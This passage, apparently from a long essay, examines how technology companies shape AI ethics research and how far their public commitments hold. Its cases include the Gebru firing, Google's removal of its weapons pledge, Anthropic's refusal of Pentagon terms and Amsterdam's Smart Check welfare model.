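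Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that reliance on these closed models grew in every part of the world. Among papers that used or built on a model and whose authors all worked in poorer countries, the share relying on closed models rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent. In China, where the government pays for more of the research, the share was only 3 per cent.

The form of support may matter as well as who gives it. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits (allowances to spend on one company's computers) were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to use one, plausibly because a donated processor can run any model, while credits work only on the donor's platform. But only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and the 3.8-point difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically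 significant when the researchers kept only papers with full information on the authors' countries.

### Which questions researchers ask

A company can change what a field studies without asking anyone to change topic. Suppose 100 people research the harms of social media. Half study how companies design their platforms and half study how users behave, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then gives grants to 25 of the people studying users, and they hire assistants and publish three papers a year each. The field still produces 50 papers a year on design but now produces 100 on users, even though every researcher is still doing the work they believe in.

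*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cardiology of what philosophers of science call "industrial selection". Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. The money helped these scientists become prominent, and as they did, their methods spread.

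The best evidence of an industry tilt in technology research comes from work on social media, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The study can't show whether the money drew researchers towards users' behaviour or went to people who already studied it, but selective funding of the second kind would affect the field in much the same way.

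The evidence about AI is less direct. In 2022 Birhane and colleagues published a close reading of the 100 influential papers covered in her thesis. Their authors mostly justified the work by its performance, efficiency or novelty. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. These findings describe what the field values, but they don't show that company money shaped those values, because many researchers without it also want better performance.

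In 2024, Nur Ahmed and colleagues examined companies' research output, using more than six million articles. Most companies working on AI had published little or nothing on its ethical and social effects, and those that had covered a narrower range of topics than universities did. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found a smaller difference. High-risk uses and what happens after a product's release accounted for 4 per cent of the company papers it sampled and 6 per cent of the academic ones. Universities neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did, possibly because companies have influenced them or because the subjects are hard to study without inside access.

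In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding searched about 10,000 conference papers and found that company and university authors used words about social impact at similar rates. But university papers took up fashionable technical topics about two years after company papers did. Companies may therefore lead the field by producing methods that others want to use, even when they don't fund the later work.

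### Whether money changes the answers

Medical researchers can test for biased conclusions because many trials examine similar treatments. Reviews of those trials show that studies funded by a manufacturer report better results for its products. Research on second-hand smoke showed a similar link between tobacco companies' money and findings. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, stress that sponsored medical studies can be well conducted. The bias can come from which results the sponsor publishes and how the researchers interpret them.

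Researchers on AI fairness seldom repeat the same test on the same product, so nobody has been able to make a comparable study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues instead show how much freedom a company has to choose its statistical standards. When Meta's staff looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a result as significant if chance would produce one like it less than 10 per cent of the time. Meta and academics later used a stricter standard in a project on the 2020 American election. They treated a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform as insignificant, although it would have met the looser standard. A stricter standard is good practice when a study measures many outcomes, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but a reader who sees only one of the studies will not notice it.

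Young and colleagues use the pymetrics audit as their main example. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The company had also set the audit's criteria. The lead researcher, Christo Wilson, was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers did not see the authors' names and may not have known who had paid for the audit. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the results had been bad for the company. That is a guess, and the published paper did disclose its funding and the limits on its scope.

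They also object to how the conference is run. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies, and nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. The sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. These facts show who had access to the organisers, but not how they used it. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied how company sponsorship affects academic conferences.

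Abdalla and Abdalla took their title from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They admit choosing the comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, because colleagues had been defensive about their own funding. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents about their motives. The comparison helps show what to look for, but it can't make up for the lack of similar evidence about technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to know what those companies intend.

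### An insider's account

Rodrigo Ochigame, who also wrote the history of how insurers used statistics to deflect civil rights activists, worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, an account of that work published in *The Intercept* in December 2019, Ochigame argued that the lab's promotion of ethical AI had served an effort by Silicon Valley companies to avoid binding restrictions.

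Ochigame distinguished three possibilities for a controversial technology: no legal regulation, mild regulation that requires technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies could accept voluntary principles or mild rules. Talk of ethical AI gave them a respectable way to support either while opposing a ban, and academic partners made their position look disinterested.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and universities and campaign groups joined it. Abdalla and Abdalla quote the article's judgment that no non-profit member "has any power in this partnership". Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes. The article also reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

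Google has denied the broader charge, saying that a wish to influence policy does not drive its work with universities "in any way". A former member of its policy staff disputed this and described using a professor for that purpose. A better objection to Ochigame's title is that computer scientists held their first workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014, before the Partnership existed. Companies therefore did not invent the subject, though they may have helped determine which parts of it grew. Ochigame saw one laboratory from the inside, so the account is much more informative about Ito's circle than about other researchers.

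### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

Researchers employed by a company depend on it more directly than those it funds through grants. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender and others, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices in the text they are trained on. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

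Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, set conditions for removing her name, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately, in December 2020. Gebru says she was fired, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which she criticised its treatment of women and minority staff.

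Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Journalists reported that she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The two sides disagree about motives, but even by Google's account, its managers could stop employees from putting their names to academic work. FAccT's independent reviewers did not share the view that the paper was unfit to publish, and accepted it. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents showing that Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain topics.

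Google had welcomed earlier work by the same researchers. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues had proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) notes that Google promoted the idea on its website, but reports finding no similar post about the later paper. Model cards make a product easier to use responsibly, while the later paper questioned whether Google should keep building larger models. The draft of the European Union's AI Act also referred to model cards, according to *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024).

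Company employees have written some of the sharpest criticism of the field. Microsoft (2022) listed its part in that year's FAccT: sponsorship, 17 accepted papers, a keynote speaker and several committee members. The committee members included danah boyd and Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote the papers on the traps of abstraction and on measuring fairness. A ban on company staff would have excluded both. Still, their papers mostly concern how researchers across a whole field think, which threatens an employer less than criticism of its next product. In an anonymous survey of FAccT participants for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one respondent wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Another hoped that the conference could let industry contribute, because many good researchers work there.

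### The paragraph about society

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to describe the possible effects of their research on society, including harmful ones. Thousands of them had never been asked to do this before. They also had to disclose their funding and any financial conflicts of interest.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of the statements. Authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, some in detail and others in general terms. Authors could also write that the requirement did not apply to their work, as many theorists might reasonably do.

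NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement the next year with a question about negative effects in a longer checklist, where authors could answer "no" and explain why. The International Conference on Machine Learning later required an impact statement but supplied a sentence for authors with nothing unusual to report. The sentence says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is reasonable for a paper on an abstract theorem, but it also lets authors satisfy the rule without thinking about the consequences of their work.

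A statement at the end of a project comes too late to change much. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University programme that required applicants for AI funding to explain their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines could ask for changes, and the programme released the money only after the review was complete. Of the 41 proposals in the first year, all the large ones and 29 per cent of the small ones went back to the panel at least once.

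In a survey after the review, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said it had influenced their project's design. Bernstein and colleagues were assessing a scheme they had designed, and applicants had reason to answer favourably because they might face the panel again. The funding programme also still made the final decision. But the review reached researchers while they could still choose different data or partners.

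### Money from elsewhere

Replacing company money would not remove funders' agendas. The American military shaped early computer science, and foundations also choose which causes to support. FAccT's sponsors have included the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive. When a watchdog group criticised Google's payments to academics, Google pointed out that the group had received money from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that Google's reply relied on the same argument they make, that funding affects research.

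Public money can also pay for ethics work that has little substance. In a comment on the Daily Nous post about ethics-washing by Lisa Herzog and colleagues, the philosopher Paula Boddington recalled joining an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years earlier. The research was already under way and she had nothing to do, so she spent three years inventing tasks. She believed the project had included an ethicist to improve its chances of getting a grant.

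If every funder has an agenda, that is a good reason to want several kinds of funder. It is a weaker defence of company funding, because a foundation usually does not sell the product under study or control the data needed to study it.

### Disclosure, distance and refusal

The mildest safeguard is to require researchers to disclose their ties to companies, but they often fail to do so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42 per cent of articles about social media that declared no competing interests had an author with a tie covered by the journal's disclosure rules. Public records also miss most company funding. When the team compared editors' CVs with those records, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

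Young and colleagues want a registry that records the funding of laboratories, departments and universities over many years. Universities often pool their money, so a student may not know which company is paying for her work. With a registry, she would not have to find out herself, and outsiders could study companies' influence without relying on each author's memory.

Abdalla and Abdalla prefer ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and academics, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. But researchers often need a company's data or permission to study its product. Abdalla and Abdalla hope laws will force companies to give independent academics access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation, partly because joint projects can carry academic findings into products. They want journals to check conflict-of-interest declarations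 and penalise people who hide ties.

Herzog and colleagues think individual integrity is not enough. They describe a case, based on a real one, in which an assistant professor of law refused to be ethics adviser to a surveillance project because it conflicted with human rights. The applicants named her anyway. She complained to the funding agency but got no reply, and the project went ahead. Even when a refusal is respected, the funder can usually find someone less scrupulous. People can then excuse accepting the role by telling themselves that a replacement would do it worse.

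Their answer is for academics to agree on which collaborations they will all refuse. A researcher who turns down a project then knows that her colleagues will do the same, and the excuse loses its force. They do not specify which collaborations those should be, and they admit that policing one's peers damages working relationships. Universities have little reason to help, because they gain income and prestige from the partnerships.

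In 2018 a group of privacy scholars withdrew from the Amsterdam Privacy Conference because one of its sponsors was Palantir, which supplied software to American immigration enforcement. The next year, others asked the Privacy Law Scholars Conference to drop Palantir, and the organisers did. A conference can replace a sponsor fairly easily, but researchers would find it much harder to agree to stop using a company's models, because many now need them for their experiments.

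## Commitments that cost something

A conference gives up little by refusing money from a sponsor it can easily replace, so outsiders learn little from the refusal about how strongly the organisers feel. Outsiders can judge companies' promises about AI in the same way, by asking what the companies give up to make and keep them.

### When a promise is informative

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals something others can't observe directly. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain when signals work. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one. If it were equally hard for everyone, employers would learn nothing from it.

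Two hypothetical software firms look the same to customers. The sincere firm intends to release only products that pass an ethical review, and the insincere firm will release anything that sells. Looking responsible is worth 10 to either firm, and publishing a principles document costs each 1. Letting an outside body veto releases costs the sincere firm 6, mostly in delays, and the insincere firm 15, because the body would block many more of its products.

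| | Sincere firm | Insincere firm |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes principles | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Accepts an outside veto | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

If customers give full credit for a principles document, both firms publish one and customers learn nothing from it. The sincere firm has no reason to accept the veto, since it gets 9 without it and 4 with it. But if customers stop giving credit for documents, the sincere firm gains by accepting the veto while the insincere firm would still lose by accepting it, so customers can tell the firms apart.

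A promise is informative only if it costs the sincere firm less than the reward and the insincere firm more. A high cost alone is not enough. If a charitable donation cost each firm 8 and the reward were 10, both would donate, and the donation would not show which firm was sincere.

The reward for looking responsible can also change. If it rose to 20, both firms would accept the veto, and if it fell to 3, neither would. If looking responsible became a liability, worth −2, both firms would take down even their principles documents. A customer might then infer that both had been insincere all along, even though one of them had been sincere.

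Real companies don't come in two types, and outsiders rarely know their costs. Many promises also cost nothing at first and become expensive only when a customer or government wants what the company promised not to supply. The company's response is then better evidence of its commitment than the original announcement.

### The face recognition pauses

Over four days in June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

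The pauses seem to have cost the companies little. Microsoft said it had no police customers, and CNBC reported that face recognition brought IBM no significant revenue. Amazon's pause was more surprising, because it did have police customers and had spent the previous year disputing researchers' findings about its product's errors. But public anger at the police made a pause unusually rewarding that month, so even an insincere company would have had good reason to announce one.

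The companies' later conduct is more informative. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon said its pause covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, which left other uses open. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system that would let police match faces. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the software was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance.

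Microsoft extended its restrictions in 2024 by barring American police departments from using OpenAI's models for face recognition through its cloud service. But its 2020 promise had covered police departments but not federal agencies, and emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

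By 2024, none of the three companies had announced an end to its pledge, but IBM and Amazon were interpreting theirs narrowly. Each company alone decided whether it had kept its pledge.

### Google's promise on weapons

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew the contract and adopted AI principles in response. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the applications Google said it would not pursue included weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

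The pledge may have cost Google a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The company withdrew from the competition in October 2018, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost even without the pledge.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. When Love, Solon and Alba asked why for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025), a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. In the new principles, Google promises due diligence to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights. This promise is so vague that Google could hardly break it, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the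 reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025).

Google has since become a large supplier to the military. The Pentagon's AI platform, which runs on Google's Gemini, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million a day by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Using it to draft a memo would not have broken the 2018 pledge. An agreement announced on 1 May 2026 comes closer to what the pledge was about. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists Google among eight companies covered by agreements on using AI on classified networks, where outsiders can't see what it is used for.

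Alex Turner, a researcher, opposed Google's Pentagon deal while working at the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis may have meant the values behind them, but Google has removed its list of things it would refuse to do.

### The retreat from equity language

Companies' promises about equity came under a different kind of pressure in 2025, when the American government began to oppose such language. In January, President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A false certificate could expose a company to triple damages. In March, WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside partners of its AI Safety Institute, removing the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI"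 and "AI fairness" from the work it expected of them and adding a request to reduce "ideological bias".

Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers. The concern had a basis in a real failure the year before, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to anyone else. An accompanying plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies follow.

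In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the order into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. This turned the policy from a statement of principle into terms that companies had to meet to sell to one of their largest customers.

Many companies changed their language before the July order. Meta ended its main diversity programmes in January 2025. Google dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups in February and told staff that, as a federal contractor, it was reviewing what the new orders required. TechCrunch reported in March that the web page for one of Google's responsible AI teams no longer used "equity" or "marginalized communities". OpenAI replaced a page about its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion with one about "dynamic teams". Anthropic took down a list of voluntary commitments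 it had made under President Biden, including one to research bias and discrimination. After press reports, the company said it still stood by them.

Not every company retreated. Apple's board asked shareholders to reject a proposal to end the company's diversity programmes, and 97 per cent of the votes were against the proposal, though Apple's chief executive said that changes in the law might force adjustments.

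### Counting OpenAI's words

Deleted pages are easy to notice but may not be typical of what a company publishes. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, measured OpenAI's vocabulary more systematically. They collected 424 articles from its website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They grouped related words into concepts, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and used a computer to count 75 such concepts by year. They also read the passages that mentioned ethics.

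| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in writing for academics, appearing in 31 of the 180 publications the researchers checked, which suggests that OpenAI adjusts its language to its readers.

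OpenAI's website had hardly ever used the word "ethics", so the study doesn't show a retreat from ethics. The figures are raw counts, so "safety" may appear more often partly because OpenAI published more text. The main table contains no terms for equity or fairness, and the data end in the month of Trump's order. Words also change their meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its next action.

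Wilfley and colleagues report finding "significant ethics washing", but a study of vocabulary can't establish that. A company could protect people from discrimination and call the work "safety", or publish weekly essays on ethics without protecting anyone.

### Why companies might drop a promise

A company might remove a promise from its website for more than one reason at once. Critics often conclude that the company never meant the promise, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

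| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The company was never sincere | Records from before the change show that the work had little money and no influence on products |
| It faced a legal or commercial threat | Companies with federal contracts change first and most, keep the old language in other countries, and restore it when the threat passes |
| It changed its mind | Managers give the same reasons in private as in public, and act on them even where this loses money |
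| The work continues under another name | The same staff run the same tests, can still delay a release, and publish results for the same groups |

The threat is the best-supported explanation so far for the decline in equity language. The changes clustered in the first months of a new administration, and Google mentioned its position as a contractor. But some companies had already closed or shrunk their ethics teams between 2022 and 2024, so the threat can't explain the whole decline.

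Some evidence also suggests that work continued under other names. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, two weeks after the order on "woke AI", still included a standard test of social stereotypes. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias, which is closer to what the government had asked for. A company may have good reasons to test for both, but someone worried about racial discrimination should check that the political tests haven't replaced the tests of stereotypes.

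Google's change on weapons is harder to explain. Its argument about democracies could reflect a real change of mind, since war in Europe and competition with China had altered many people's views of military technology. The change also served Google's commercial interests, because OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and refusing such work would have left it to rivals. Records of Google's internal discussions before the decision would help separate these explanations, but outsiders don't have them.

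When a company drops a promise, the public loses a way to hold it to account, even if the company's work doesn't change. While Google's list was up, employees and journalists could quote it when criticizing a particular contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did the opposite when keeping a promise became expensive. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

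According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses", and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

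Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Hegseth also threatened to compel the company under a different law to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

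Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Large losses helped its case in that lawsuit, and a judge suspended many of the measures in March. But Amodei knew the main penalty before he refused, so his decision is far stronger evidence of commitment than the 2020 pauses in selling face recognition. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", though the term usually means a display of virtue that carries no penalty for the speaker, and the government had attached a heavy one to refusing.

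### The government's case

The government's argument has two parts. The first, a practical one, is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work, and a supplier's restrictions might stop it at a bad moment. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges noted that Anthropic builds some restrictions into Claude, and that these had blocked requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

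The second part concerns who should decide. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belong to the president and the public, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues in more measured terms that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. This is a serious objection even for people who agree with Anthropic's limits, because another company could use the same power to impose limits they dislike.

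Judge Rita Lin in California had ruled against the government in August, in a parallel case under a different law. She found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The blocked requests the government kept citing came from a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

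The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk because it refused a contract term. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

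The courts are deciding whether the penalty was lawful, not whether Anthropic meant its promise. Its refusal is good evidence that it meant these two limits, but only these two. A company that sells itself on safety also gains more than most from looking responsible, and Anthropic might have lost customers and staff by giving in. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly that current models are too unreliable, so that objection could lapse as models improve. The case doesn't show how carefully Anthropic tests its models for discrimination, or that it is generally reluctant to work with the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, includes Anthropic among four companies with close ties to the military.

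Other suppliers have now seen that keeping such a commitment can lead to a ban. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". In the example of the two firms, if a government raised the sincere firm's cost from 6 to 12, neither firm would be willing to make the promise, and customers would again be unable to tell them apart.

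## Giving affected people a say, or a veto

A company that makes a costly promise still decides what to promise and when to stop keeping it. Some campaigners and researchers would rather give that power to the people an AI system affects. Organisations often invite those people to take part in design, but taking part may give them a good deal of power or none.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks kinds of participation by how much power people have over the result. She had advised the American government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. The table illustrates her eight rungs, from the bottom up, with the example of a city that buys software for checking welfare claims.

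| Rung | Arnstein's group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Non-participation | The city puts claimants on a committee so that it can say they approve |
| Therapy | Non-participation | It holds sessions to cure claimants of their worries |
| Informing | Tokenism | It sends them a leaflet about the software |
| Consultation | Tokenism | It asks for their views and promises nothing |
| Placation | Tokenism | It gives them seats on a body that it can overrule |
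| Partnership | Citizen power | Neither side can change the agreed rules alone |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants have most of the votes, or a veto |
| Citizen control | Citizen power | Claimants run the programme |

Arnstein admitted that her ladder might need 150 rungs in real life, and that citizens differ in what they want, as do officials. A higher rung isn't always better. Many claimants don't want to run a welfare office, and a committee with a veto could use it against other claimants.

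Participation-washing means consulting affected people in a way that gives them no influence on the decision. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of it in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They pointed out that huge numbers of people already take part in machine learning, for instance by labelling pictures, often with little or no pay and no say in how companies use the results. A design workshop can be just as one-sided if the company takes the ideas it likes and never contacts the participants again. An organisation that offers people little power can avoid the charge by being open about it, as when a city says that it is only asking for opinions.

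Fernando Delgado and colleagues analysed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Most projects consulted people about their preferences or about details of a system that somebody else had already decided to build, and few let them decide whether to build it. Deng and colleagues found companies starting to involve outsiders such as data labellers, end users and subject experts, often with friction. But the end user of hiring software is a recruiter, so a company can consult its users without consulting any rejected applicants. It is hard to tell from published projects how often participants stop a system, because a project stopped at the outset may never produce a paper.

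### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and decides whether to send it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year. They also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

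Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Their main account, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes unusually thorough precautions. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The team also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software.

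The team then had to choose a fairness metric. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality. A wrong flag here is an application the model picked out that did not need investigating.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
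| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. The reason was humane, but the metric protects blameless applicants less than it seems to. The table implies that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, the risk of being flagged would have been 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant and 35 per cent for a blameless non-Dutch applicant.

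### The council's objections

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that created the council, the city's executive had to weigh the council's advice but did not have to follow it.

Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It found processing so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that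 the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

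The council's role was placation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because it had real influence over the model's inputs but no say in whether the city used a model. Officials granted the part of the complaint that improved their product. Co-optation usually begins this way, although the officials did not hide that the council had asked them to stop.

### Reweighting and the pilot

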